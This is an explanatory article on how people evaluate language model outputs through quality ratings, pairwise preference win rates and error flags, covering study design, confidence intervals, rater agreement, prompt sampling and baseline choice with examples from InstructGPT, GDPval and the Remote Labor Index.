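# Human evaluation of language model outputs: quality ratings, preference win rates and error flags

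## Three ways of asking people to judge an output

A language model takes a written request, called a prompt, and produces a written response, called an output. In human evaluation, people called raters judge outputs, and their judgements are turned into numbers, usually to compare one system with another. Raters may be crowd workers, trained contractors or experts in the subject. The three main methods are to rate an output on a scale whose points have written descriptions, to choose between it and a competing output, and to mark whether it contains a specified error.

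### Why people still do the judging

A program can check a sum or test whether code works, but many requests to an assistant, such as for a summary, a difficult email or advice, have many good answers that may share few phrases. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score a text by its overlap with a human-written reference, so a correct answer in unexpected words can score poorly. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, found such metrics in 80% of the empirical papers on text generation at two 2018 conferences, even though researchers had repeatedly shown that the scores tracked human judgement poorly. They would keep the metrics for quick checks during development and use people to assess a system's overall quality.

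The more serious alternative to human judges today is another language model, which is given the output and some criteria and returns a score or a choice. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces the spread of this method, "LLM-as-a-judge", into model comparison, data filtering and the training of new models. It is cheap, and on some tasks it works well. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 datasets that people had already judged (*LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, 2024). On one dataset about following instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.84 against the human labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On another, about the safety of medical answers, it scored 0.01, partly because models in that domain tended to give explanations when the task required a verdict.

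Those models are now old, and better ones presumably do better, but a stronger judge does not remove every difficulty. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had model judges score 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had also scored. Between the smallest judge and the largest, which was 64 times its size, the correlation with the experts' scores rose from 0.13 to about 0.55 (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one). The correlation with the crowd workers' scores stayed near zero, and was 0.04 for the largest judge. These results come from one dataset and one family of models, but they suggest that a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans and be tested against judgements collected from them.

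People also still judge outputs when the work is complicated. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare model outputs with the work of professionals in 44 occupations, and trained an automated grader to imitate the experts' judgments. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Despite this small gap, the team still recommended expert comparison. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had AI agents carry out freelance projects such as animation and product design, and concluded that automated graders were not capable of inspecting the results.

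Human evaluation takes considerable time. A single comparison in GDPval took an expert more than an hour on average. People also make mistakes. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, treats human judgement as a measurement that can go wrong like any other and therefore has to be designed.

### One output, judged three ways

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its assistant (the candidate) should replace the current release (the baseline). In this invented example, the company picks 400 prompts and has three raters judge the outputs for each. One prompt calls for a two-sentence reply to a customer who wants to collect a parcel at 6 p.m. on Friday, and gives the shop's closing time as 5 p.m. The candidate writes: "Thank you for getting in touch. We close at 5 p.m. on Friday, but you are welcome to collect your parcel on Saturday morning."

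To rate this output, a rater reads it on its own and gives it a number from 1 to 5. The scale has anchors, which are written descriptions of what particular numbers mean, usually with an example. Suppose the anchor for 3 describes a reply that the user could send after one correction. The rater gives this output a 3 because the user would have to correct one detail, the Saturday opening, which isn't in the prompt. Averaged over many prompts, these ratings measure how good the outputs are, as defined by the anchors.

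For a comparison, the rater also sees the baseline's output, with no sign of which system wrote which: "I'm afraid we close at 5 p.m. on Friday, so 6 will be too late. Could you come earlier that day?" She prefers this one, so the candidate loses the comparison. The candidate's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. It should be reported with the rule for counting ties, since raters will find many pairs about equally good. The win rate shows only whether the candidate is better than the system we have, so it can be high even when both are bad.

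In the third, narrower method, the rater answers yes or no to a question about one fault, such as whether the output states as fact something the prompt does not support. The parcel reply does, so it gets an error flag. It gets no flag for length because it stays within the limit. The flag rate is the share of outputs with a given flag. It measures how often that failure occurs but not its severity, which is the harm or extra work the error would cause the user. For the parcel reply, that might be a wasted trip to a locked shop.

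The three judgements need not agree. A rater in a hurry might miss the invented Saturday opening, give the candidate's reply a 5 and prefer it to the baseline's because it seems more helpful. Asking her to flag errors at least gets her to check the reply against the prompt, but she may still miss the error. *Human feedback is not gold standard* reports experiments in which how assertive an output sounded skewed the rate at which people perceived factual errors in it.

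People who build assistants sometimes call error flags "bug flags", but the name is informal and rarely appears in the literature. *Human feedback is not gold standard* uses "error annotation", the 2026 review uses "binary judgments", and other researchers call them binary labels or simply metadata. Ratings are often called "Likert scores", and comparisons are often called "preferences" or "pairwise" evaluation. Studies also differ in the qualities that raters judge and the scales they use.

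### A study that used all three: InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected all three kinds of judgement in one study, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The systems are long out of date, but the study's design is still a useful example. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. So the team trained it further, first on demonstrations that people had written and then, by reinforcement learning, to produce the kinds of output that people ranked highly. They called the result InstructGPT and ran the evaluation to find out whether people preferred it.

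The raters were about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. Customers had typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's web interface, and the team tested only on customers whose prompts had not been used in training. For each prompt, a contractor rated the overall quality of each output separately from 1 to 7 and answered a set of yes/no questions about it, then ranked all the outputs from best to worst. The rating interface encouraged ties between outputs that seemed about equally good.

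There were eleven yes/no labels, which the paper calls metadata. Four concerned whether the output did its job: whether it failed to follow the instruction, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, made things up, or satisfied a constraint in the instruction. The rest covered sexual content, violent content, encouraging or failing to discourage violence or self-harm, denigrating a protected group, harmful advice, expressing an opinion and expressing a moral judgement. Not all of these labels flag errors, since satisfying a constraint is a success and the user may have wanted an opinion. The researchers dropped an earlier label, "potentially harmful", because it made the contractors speculate too much about how the text would eventually be used.

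The team chose the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations (the supervised model) as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the systems tested. InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of its comparisons with this baseline, while two versions of GPT-3 that the team had trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, won 29.8 ± 2% and 26.8 ± 2% respectively. Against a very weak baseline, all three might have won nearly every comparison, which would have made it hard to tell how much they differed.

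The best-known results come from direct comparisons that don't use this baseline. In 85 ± 3% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's. The rate fell to 71 ± 4% against "few-shot" GPT-3, the same model with a prefix added to each prompt to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best prefix. The drop from 85% to 71% suggests that a fair part of GPT-3's disadvantage came from how people were prompting it.

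The 1–7 ratings largely followed the preferences. The labels gave some idea of why raters preferred InstructGPT. Its outputs failed the instruction less often, followed explicit constraints more often and were more often appropriate for a customer assistant. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, they contained made-up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Even for these four labels, the team had to pool models of different sizes to have enough data. The other seven categories, which include most of the alarming ones, occurred too rarely to show differences between the models.

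The team tested two objections to the study. The first was that the contractors had also produced training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their particular tastes. But a second group, who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The second objection was that customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results did not change much on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The study did not resolve a third problem, which was that the contractors had to guess what the user wanted because they had not written the prompts themselves.

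GDPval has the same structure, but its raters are professionals in the relevant occupation, its baseline is a human expert's work, and its main measure is the win rate in blind comparisons. The best model won or tied 47.6% of the time in the 2025 paper, and roughly 74% in a poster for *GDPval* at ICLR 2026. Patwardhan and colleagues also took outputs by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to the human work and asked other experts to grade how severe the failures were. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 3% were catastrophic. In 23% of the gradings, the new expert thought the model's output was better than the human's.

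### Sample, confidence interval, power and agreement

The prompts in a study are a small sample of a much larger set. The invented company wants to know how the two systems compare on everything its users will ask, but it tested only 400 prompts. A different 400 would have produced a somewhat different win rate even if neither system had changed.

The "±" after a result shows the uncertainty that comes from sampling. InstructGPT's 85 ± 3% describes a confidence interval from 82% to 88%, the range of true values compatible with the data at the 95% level. If researchers repeated a study many times with fresh samples and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. More data makes the interval narrower. When the interval around a win rate includes 50%, with ties split evenly between the two systems, the data are not enough to tell which system is better.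 The interval accounts for chance in sampling, but not for prompts unlike those of real users or for raters who misunderstood the instructions.

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. The InstructGPT evaluation had plenty of power to detect a large preference but very little to detect a change in how often outputs denigrated a protected group, because so few outputs did. So "no significant difference" on a rare flag is weak evidence that two systems are equally safe, because a study with low power would probably find the same thing even if one system were noticeably worse.

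Agreement is how often raters give the same judgement on the same item, or how much more often they do so than chance would produce. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the second group 77.3 ± 1.3%. Mazeika and colleagues report more than 94% for the Remote Labor Index, but this does not mean their raters were better. The best agent at the time completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and when nearly everything fails, two raters who always wrote "fail" would agree perfectly without looking at the work. Low agreement can come from careless raters, vague instructions or a question on which sensible people differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings of each of a set of open-ended responses, where several answers could be equally valid, and raters disagreed much more on some responses than on others.

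High agreement between raters can also mislead. Narayanan's crowd workers agreed with one another, and one worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their ratings varied with the news article being summarised and hardly at all with which of the 16 systems had written the summary, so using them to choose a summariser would have meant choosing more or less at random.

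## Choosing which measures to collect

A study can collect ratings, comparisons and error flags together, but each takes rater time, and when the measures conflict, the researchers have to choose which one to rely on. It is better to make that choice before seeing the results, based on the decision the study will inform.

### Four decisions

Whether to release a version depends on whether it is good enough for users. Ratings can show this if their anchors describe something that matters to the company, such as whether a user could send the reply without changes. A win rate can't, because it depends on the opponent. However, an average rating is a poor guide to rare disasters. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, point out that even a small share of offensive outputs may make a consumer product unusable, however good the rest are. A release decision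 therefore also needs error flags for the faults that would block release, especially because overall ratings tend to under-weight factual errors.

Comparisons are well suited to choosing between two systems. Raters see both outputs for the same prompt, so neither system gets harder prompts than the other. The win rate shows which system people prefer and how often, but not how large the difference in quality is or what causes it.

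Error flags are the most useful measure for finding what to fix. A high flag rate for unsupported claims gives an engineer a starting point, whereas a mean rating of 3.4 gives little indication of what to change. However, raters can flag only the faults that somebody thought to list.

Tracking quality over months requires a measure that keeps its meaning while the systems, and often the raters, change. If each new version beats the previous one in 55% of comparisons, that doesn't show how the fifth would do against the first. People may prefer version B to A because it is shorter and C to B because it is more detailed, yet still prefer A to C. Comparing every version with one frozen baseline works better until new versions win nearly every time and the win rate can barely rise. Ratings and flags with unchanged wording don't have this problem, but raters' standards can drift. To check for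 drift, evaluators can include some old outputs in each round and see whether they still get the same ratings.

### How a good rating can go with a poor win rate

Here are invented ratings for ten prompts, separate from the company's 400-prompt study. We assume that raters prefer the output they would rate higher.

| Prompt | Candidate's rating | Baseline's rating | Preferred output |
|---|---|---|---|
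| 1 to 9 | 4 on each | 5 on each | Baseline's, all nine times |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | Candidate's |
| All ten | Mean 4.0 | Mean 4.6 | Candidate wins 1 of 10 |

The candidate has a mean rating of 4.0 out of 5 but a win rate of 10%, because its outputs are good and the baseline's are nearly always a little better. Against a baseline rated 3 every time, the same candidate would have the same mean rating and win all ten comparisons.

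If the baseline got its 1 on prompt 10 for dangerous medical advice, the company might reasonably prefer the candidate anyway. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky raise this as a general objection to comparisons: people may prefer a system's outputs more than half the time and still not want the system, because it sometimes fails catastrophically. The means don't reveal the problem either, since the baseline's is higher, so somebody has to count the 1s or flag the fault.

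Mean ratings are least trustworthy when two systems are close in quality, because a rater with only five points to choose from has to round. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider a rater who judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Suppose all of system X's outputs are worth 3.9, while half of system Y's are worth 3.1 and half 4.1. X is better on average, by 3.9 to 3.6. But after rounding, X gets all 4s and Y gets half 4s and half 5s, so Y has the higher mean rating, by 4.5 to 4.0. Such rounding can reverse the order only if the true averages are within a point of each other, which is common when a new version is a small improvement on the old one. In this example, comparisons wouldn't identify the better system either, because each would win half the time.

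The same paper tested ratings on stories written by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes. Earlier work suggested five results that a sound method should reproduce. Mean ratings on a 1–5 scale reproduced two of them, but also placed the human stories significantly below the largest model's, which the paper describes as probably wrong. Raters also read outputs from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one system to the other, and these estimates reproduced all five results.

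### Two studies that ran several methods on the same material

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had students hold 100 conversations of about 30 turns with each of four chatbots. The team selected the chatbots in October 2021, so the chatbots' faults are a poor guide to those of a current assistant, but the comparison of evaluation methods is still useful.

Crowd workers then judged the conversations in four ways. They rated each whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as relevance, consistency and overall quality, and rated every chatbot turn on the same eight. They also chose the better of two conversations on each quality. Finally, they gave every chatbot turn yes/no labels for 16 behaviours. Most of these were faults, such as self-contradiction, but a few were neutral or desirable, such as showing empathy.

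A second worker judged 100 of the conversations so that agreement could be measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the yes/no labels had higher alphas than most of the ratings and comparisons, which had similar alphas to each other. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, a follow-up by the same team (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), reports alphas for both ratings and comparisons. Those for ratings of whole conversations ranged from 0.13 for grammar to 0.41 for informativeness, and those for comparisons ranged from 0.10 for engagingness to 0.51 for consistency. For overall quality, the alpha was higher for comparisons (0.47) than for ratings (0.29), though only 54 pairs of conversations had a second judgement.

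The researchers also tested each measure's sensitivity by counting how many of the six possible pairs among the four chatbots it could distinguish at the 5% significance level. They used 32 conversations per chatbot (or 32 pairs of conversations per pair of chatbots).

| Method | Pairs told apart, average per measure | Lowest and highest | Estimated cost for 400 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 yes/no labels on each turn | 3.3 of 6 | 0 and 6 | $3,414 |
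| 8 ratings of each turn | 3.3 of 6 | 1 and 5 | $2,658 |
| 8 ratings of each conversation | 2.3 of 6 | 1 and 3 | $374 |
| 8 comparisons of two conversations | 0.8 of 6 | 0 and 2 | $290 |

The label for getting facts wrong separated all six pairs. The label for antisocial behaviour separated none, because the chatbots were almost never rude.

The poor result for comparisons in the last row probably understates how useful they can be for evaluating an assistant. These workers compared two long conversations about different things, whereas the raters in the invented study compare two answers to the same prompt. Finch and colleagues left out a turn-by-turn comparison because no two turns had the same history. The labels and turn ratings also had the advantage of about 15 judgements per conversation instead of one, which is why they cost so much more. Workers had to pass a training session before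 they could label anything, while the paper describes no such session for ratings or comparisons.

The labels did identify problems to fix. The chatbots violated common sense in about 15–20% of their responses and ignored what the user had said in about 10%. Commonsense errors were also among the best predictors of how the students judged the quality of their own conversations. For measuring overall quality, though, the researchers thought rating whole conversations might be the most cost-effective, and they recommended adding labels to find particular strengths and weaknesses.

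Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tried six methods on far less material. They gave four models a paragraph from their institute's intranet and a question about it. From each model's 20 answers, they kept one of the best and one of the worst. Twenty participants judged these eight texts, with five assigned to each of the four quantitative methods: rating from 1 to 5, comparing in pairs, picking the best and worst of four, or answering yes or no on each quality. The other two methods, interviews and written comments, were used alongside these.

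GPT-4 came first under all four quantitative methods, but the order below it changed. Llama 2 came second on ratings and yes/no answers, and Luminous Base came second on paired comparisons. Mistral 7B came second on best-and-worst choices but last under the other three methods. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since different people used each method and Llama 2 led Luminous Base on ratings by only 2.89 to 2.81.

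The team also estimated the cost of a study large enough to compare the four models, paying participants €12 an hour. Direct rating would cost €169 and side-by-side testing €3,673. Side-by-side testing would cost more mainly because it would need 299 participants rather than 32, but also because it took each participant 61 minutes rather than 26.

Sample sizes projected from five people are unreliable. In the simplest case, the number of participants a study needs is proportional to the variance of the judgements divided by the square of the difference it is trying to detect, and five people give a poor estimate of both. If judgements are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from five of them runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. For the direct ratings, the projected 32 participants could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 264. This range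 does not include error in the estimated difference. If the true difference were half the estimate, the study would need four times as many participants.

The comparisons also took a long time because Popp and colleagues had participants compare every text with every other, which made 28 pairs, while the raters had only eight texts to rate. Comparing took about 2.2 minutes per pair, and rating took about 3.3 minutes per text. A company with one candidate and one baseline needs only one pair per prompt, and at these speeds comparing the two outputs would take a third of the time needed to rate them both. The real time saving is probably smaller, since some participants had started skimming texts they had already seen.

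### Is it better to compare than to rate?

The main argument for asking raters to compare outputs is that they don't have to share a scale. One rater may give a 4 to an output that another would give a 3, so an average rating depends on how strict the raters are as well as how good the outputs are. A strict rater and a lenient one can still agree about which of two outputs is better.

Some good evidence for this comes from outside language. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating. Rankings built from each expert's comparisons agreed more closely than rankings built from ratings, at 0.795 against 0.697 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The gap remained when the team equalised the number of judgements.

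The evidence for text is weaker. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations under three methods. Choosing the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, but it hardly improved agreement, with alpha rising from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English to German. Marking errors with both translations in view raised alpha more, to 0.25 and 0.36. It also made translators more consistent about marking the same error in both translations, from 27% to 67% for Chinese to English. So part of the benefit of comparison may come from seeing two outputs together, whether or not the rater has to choose between them. The study did not include plain quality ratings, and the translators did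 the one-at-a-time marking a year before they used the other two methods.

Comparison has a clearer advantage when outputs are close in quality. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) concludes that a fine-grained ranking takes significantly fewer comparisons than ratings. It is less certain that comparing is also easier for the rater. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats ratings as potentially cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, but weak at ordering close items.

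However, comparisons don't show how good an output is in absolute terms. Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings to place their paintings on a 1–5 scale. The other objection is that putting two similar outputs side by side magnifies small differences, including stylistic ones that matter little to the user.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of responses. People's choices matched the order of the ratings in only 41% of pairs. Most mismatches were mild, since in 45% of pairs one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14% of pairs, or about a third of those where both picked a winner. In one case, people choosing between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them separately marked the dense one down for not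 doing what the task asked.

The choice of method also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues improved a small model in two ways, using ratings as feedback for one version and comparisons for the other. When people compared outputs with those of a reference model, the comparison-based version's win rate was 11.2 percentage points higher than the original model's, and the ratings-based version's was 5.3 points higher. When the team calculated win rates from people's ratings instead, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-based version and 5 for the ratings-based version. The comparison-based version's 5.9-point lead had disappeared, though the small difference in the other direction doesn't mean much.

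Experiments with model judges, rather than people, test the effect of style more cleanly. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took responses that a model judge had ranked lower and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the judges' preferences in about 35% of cases when they compared responses and 9% when they scored them separately. The separate scores may have changed less partly because they are coarse, and scores that rarely change will also miss small real improvements. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that model judges' comparisons distinguished between systems much more reliably than their 0–5 scores, but that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first.

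Ratings may also depend less than comparisons on who the raters are. In their follow-up, Finch and colleagues gave the same conversations to students, crowd workers and chatbot developers, and the estimated differences between chatbots varied less across groups with ratings than with comparisons. Some groups were very small (there were only three developers), so this evidence is suggestive at best.

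Many decisions are choices between two systems, often close in quality, and this is a better reason to use comparisons than the claim that people are more consistent when they compare. That claim looks weaker for text than its popularity suggests.

### Matching the measures to the decision

The invented company has to decide whether the candidate is good enough to release and whether it is no worse than what users already have, so it is reasonable to collect all three measures. With 400 prompts and three raters per prompt, comparing the two systems takes 1,200 judgements, and rating both systems' outputs takes another 2,400.

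Adding measures raises the cost of an evaluation and lowers the quality of its annotations. In the first pilot of the chatbot study, annotators tracked four to nine labels at a time, and agreement was only 0.18. The team then split the work into tasks of one to four labels, and alpha among graduate-level annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.50. Popp and colleagues asked about ten qualities, and participants complained that some, such as readability and fluency, overlapped. A few flags that would change what the company does are more useful than a long list of measures.

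It also helps to let raters report faults that nobody anticipated. Participants in Popp and colleagues' study used the comment box irregularly, often only after a reminder, and the interviews were more informative. Talking to a handful of raters after a pilot is therefore an easy way to find out which flags are missing.

| Decision | Measure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Release a version or hold it back | Ratings against an agreed anchor, with flag rates for the faults that would block release | Faults too rare to turn up in the sample |
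| Choose between two systems | Win rate on the same prompts, with the rule for ties | Whether either system is good enough, and whether the winner sometimes fails badly |
| Find what to fix | Flag rate for each fault, with comments or interviews | Faults missing from the list, and how much each fault matters unless raters also judge severity |
| Track quality over months | Ratings and flag rates with unchanged wording, and some old outputs in every round | Improvements too small for a five-point scale, and new kinds of request that the old prompts don't cover |

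## Choosing the prompts, the baseline and the outputs to show

In October 2025, the best model in GDPval won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human professionals, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of its projects acceptably. Several models appeared in both studies, but the researchers sampled different work and asked their raters different questions about it. Any evaluation involves choices like these, and they can affect the result more than a real difference between two systems would.

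### Which prompts the result should apply to

Before collecting prompts, a team has to decide which requests the result should cover. For an existing assistant, these are usually the requests its users make, and the simplest method is to draw a random sample from the usage logs. Real requests contain spelling mistakes and leave out details, which invented test questions tend not to do. But the logs contain only what users chose to ask the current release. Users who found that it handled spreadsheets badly have probably stopped asking about them, so a candidate's improvement on spreadsheets will have little effect on the result. Sampling from all requests also gives the heaviest users the most influence. If the result should describe the typical user, the team can sample users first and then take one request from each.

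Researchers can have people write tasks when there are no logs or the logs are too private to show to raters. The main weakness of these tasks is that their writers explain too much. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's graded prompts as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues made a version with prompts 42% as long on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the attached files, and GPT-5 did worse on it. A study that uses carefully written prompts may therefore overstate how well a system handles real ones.

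GDPval's team took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each, and had experienced professionals write tasks based on their own work. Mazeika and colleagues instead bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the brief and input files for each one. They advertised in 43 of the 64 work categories on the freelance platform Upwork. They excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear, work that their evaluation platform could not display, and projects that required talking with the client or working in a team. After several rounds of review, 240 projects remained, most of them from Upwork freelancers. Because of the exclusions, an agent that completed all 240 might still be worse than people at tutoring or managing a project.

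Researchers also disagree about which population of tasks matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is so uneven across the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the strongest models where they are likely to matter most, but it would be a poor reason for a company to leave out property questions that its customers ask every day.

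### How the mix of tasks can reverse a result

Suppose an assistant's users ask two types of question, and the candidate is better than the baseline at one and worse at the other. This example is invented and separate from the 400-prompt study.

| | Order questions | Complaints | Candidate's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's win rate on each type | 60% | 30% | |
| Share of a test set with equal numbers of each | 50% | 50% | 45% |
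| Share of real use | 80% | 20% | 54% |

The overall win rate is the average of the win rates on each type of question, weighted by that type's share. For real use, that is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. The candidate therefore wins in real use but loses on the balanced test set, even though raters' judgments on each type are the same in both cases.

Similarly, in GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result, but GPT-5 did better on plain-text deliverables, while Claude led on every other file type. GPT-5 might have ranked first on a test set of text-only tasks. The text tasks also tended to come from different occupations than the other tasks, so file type may not fully explain the difference.

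A balanced test set can still be useful. If complaints made up only 2% of use, a random sample of 400 prompts would contain about eight of them, too few to learn much from. The usual solution is to stratify, which means dividing the prompts into types and deciding how many to draw from each. The team can then report each type separately and weight each by its real share of use to get the overall result.

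Weighting makes the overall result less precise. With 200 prompts of each type and real shares of 80% and 20%, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 294 prompts drawn at random from real use, assuming that judgements vary equally within both types. The estimate on complaints is better in exchange for this loss, which is equivalent to 106 prompts.

Strata are useful when the systems are likely to perform differently on them, but such strata can be hard to guess. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that took a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time the work had taken a person.

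A prompt set with equal numbers of each type implicitly gives every type equal weight. GDPval's 220 graded tasks include five from each of 44 occupations, so a small occupation counts as much in a simple average as a large one. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) reused the tasks and weighted each occupation by its sector's share of GDP and the occupation's share of employment within that sector. A company can weight prompt types by its own usage figures, as long as it fixes the weights before it sees the results.

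### Keeping the prompts unseen and the outputs unselected

A system trained on the test prompts may do well on them without being any better at new ones. Removing exact copies from the training data is not enough, because a customer often asks the same thing in slightly different words. It is safer to put all of a customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set, as the InstructGPT team did. Test prompts can also be kept private, as Mazeika and colleagues did with 230 of their projects, publishing only ten. GDPval's 220 graded prompts are public, so developers of later models have to take care to keep them out of training.

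Tuning can cause the same problem more slowly. If engineers adjust the assistant's standing instructions in response to the test results and rerun the test, they fit the assistant to those 400 prompts. They need a separate set of prompts for development so that they can hold back the test set until the candidate is final.

The team should generate the outputs with the model version, instructions and tools that users will get, and record all of these. The two systems can have different settings, as long as the team fixes them in advance and they represent how people will use each system. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its own app to use its file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code.

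Showing raters only the best of several outputs can greatly raise a system's score. If a system has a 30% chance of producing an acceptable answer to a prompt, the chance that the best of four independent attempts is acceptable is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Rerunning a prompt because the first attempt timed out or produced a broken file is a milder form of the same selection. On the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of the AI systems' deliverables had corrupted files or similar problems, and discarding those would have hidden a common reason for failure. But if the released product will make four attempts and choose one, the study should test it that way.

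Settings also affect results, even when nobody picks which outputs to show. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a desktop computer. In GDPval, GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when it was told to check its files carefully and allowed to choose the best of four attempts. The instructions removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. If engineers tune the prompt and settings for the candidate but not for the baseline, the win rate partly measures their effort.

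### What to compare the candidate with

The previous release is the natural baseline for a release decision, since users will keep it if the company rejects the candidate. The company can also run it easily. A competitor's system is more useful for finding out whether customers might leave, but the competitor can change it without notice, so the company should store the outputs with their date and version. A fixed reference model works well for tracking quality over months.

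Using a human professional's work as the baseline gives the win rate a meaning outside AI, but it costs much more. The human work in GDPval's graded set took 404 minutes per task on average, worth $361 at median wages. This baseline is also likely to become harder to match as professionals adopt AI tools. Zeinali and colleagues compared an AI system with experts working alone and with experts who used AI. The system matched or beat the experts who used AI about half as often as it did those working alone. The size of that drop is uncertain because the judge was another model, which agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

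The baseline can also be the standard an employer expects of its staff, rather than an opponent's outputs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used this baseline in *We tried to automate Epoch*, with tasks that people regularly carry out at Epoch AI, the research organisation where all three work. The leading models scored 65% on average. Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), tested six models and found that none met the employee standard. Epoch AI learns more about its own work from this comparison than it would from a win rate against last year's model, though the result may not apply to another employer.

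### When a baseline gets too old

A fixed baseline can stop being useful within a few releases. Suppose each new release beats the previous one 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.78 to 1. In a simple model where these odds multiply from one release to the next, each release would perform as follows against the fixed baseline.

| Release | Win rate against the previous release | Win rate against the fixed baseline | Gain on the fixed baseline, in percentage points |
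|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 14 (from 50%) |
| 2 | 64% | 76% | 12 |
| 3 | 64% | 85% | 9 |
| 4 | 64% | 91% | 6 |
| 5 | 64% | 95% | 4 |
| 6 | 64% | 97% | 2 |

Even if every release improves by the same amount, the win rate against a fixed baseline is barely rising by the sixth. With 400 prompts, a win rate of 95% has a confidence interval of about 2 points either way, so a team could easily conclude that the assistant had stopped improving. It is probably worth replacing the baseline once candidates beat it about four times in five.

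A baseline that is too strong also hides differences between models. On the Remote Labor Index, nearly every agent failed nearly every project, so comparison with human work showed little difference between the agents. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had raters compare the agents with each other. Raters chose whichever of two deliverables was closer to something a client would accept, and judged on quality only if both were already acceptable. Newer models generally did better than older ones in these comparisons, though all were far below the human level.

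When a team replaces a baseline, it should keep the old one for at least one more round so that it can link the results. Suppose the new baseline beats the old one 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1, and the candidate beats the new baseline 60% of the time, or 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 4.5 to 1, so the candidate should beat the old baseline about 82% of the time. In the overlapping round, raters can compare the candidate with the old baseline directly. If the win rate is close to 82%, the team can reasonably continue the old series using converted figures. If it is 70%, the odds do not multiply, perhaps because people like the two baselines for different reasons, and the team should start a new series.

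### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in practice

For each of GDPval's 220 graded tasks, the researchers generated three outputs from each model and had three experts grade each one. Sampling three outputs reduced the influence of a single lucky or unlucky attempt. It also meant nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model took roughly a working year of expert time.

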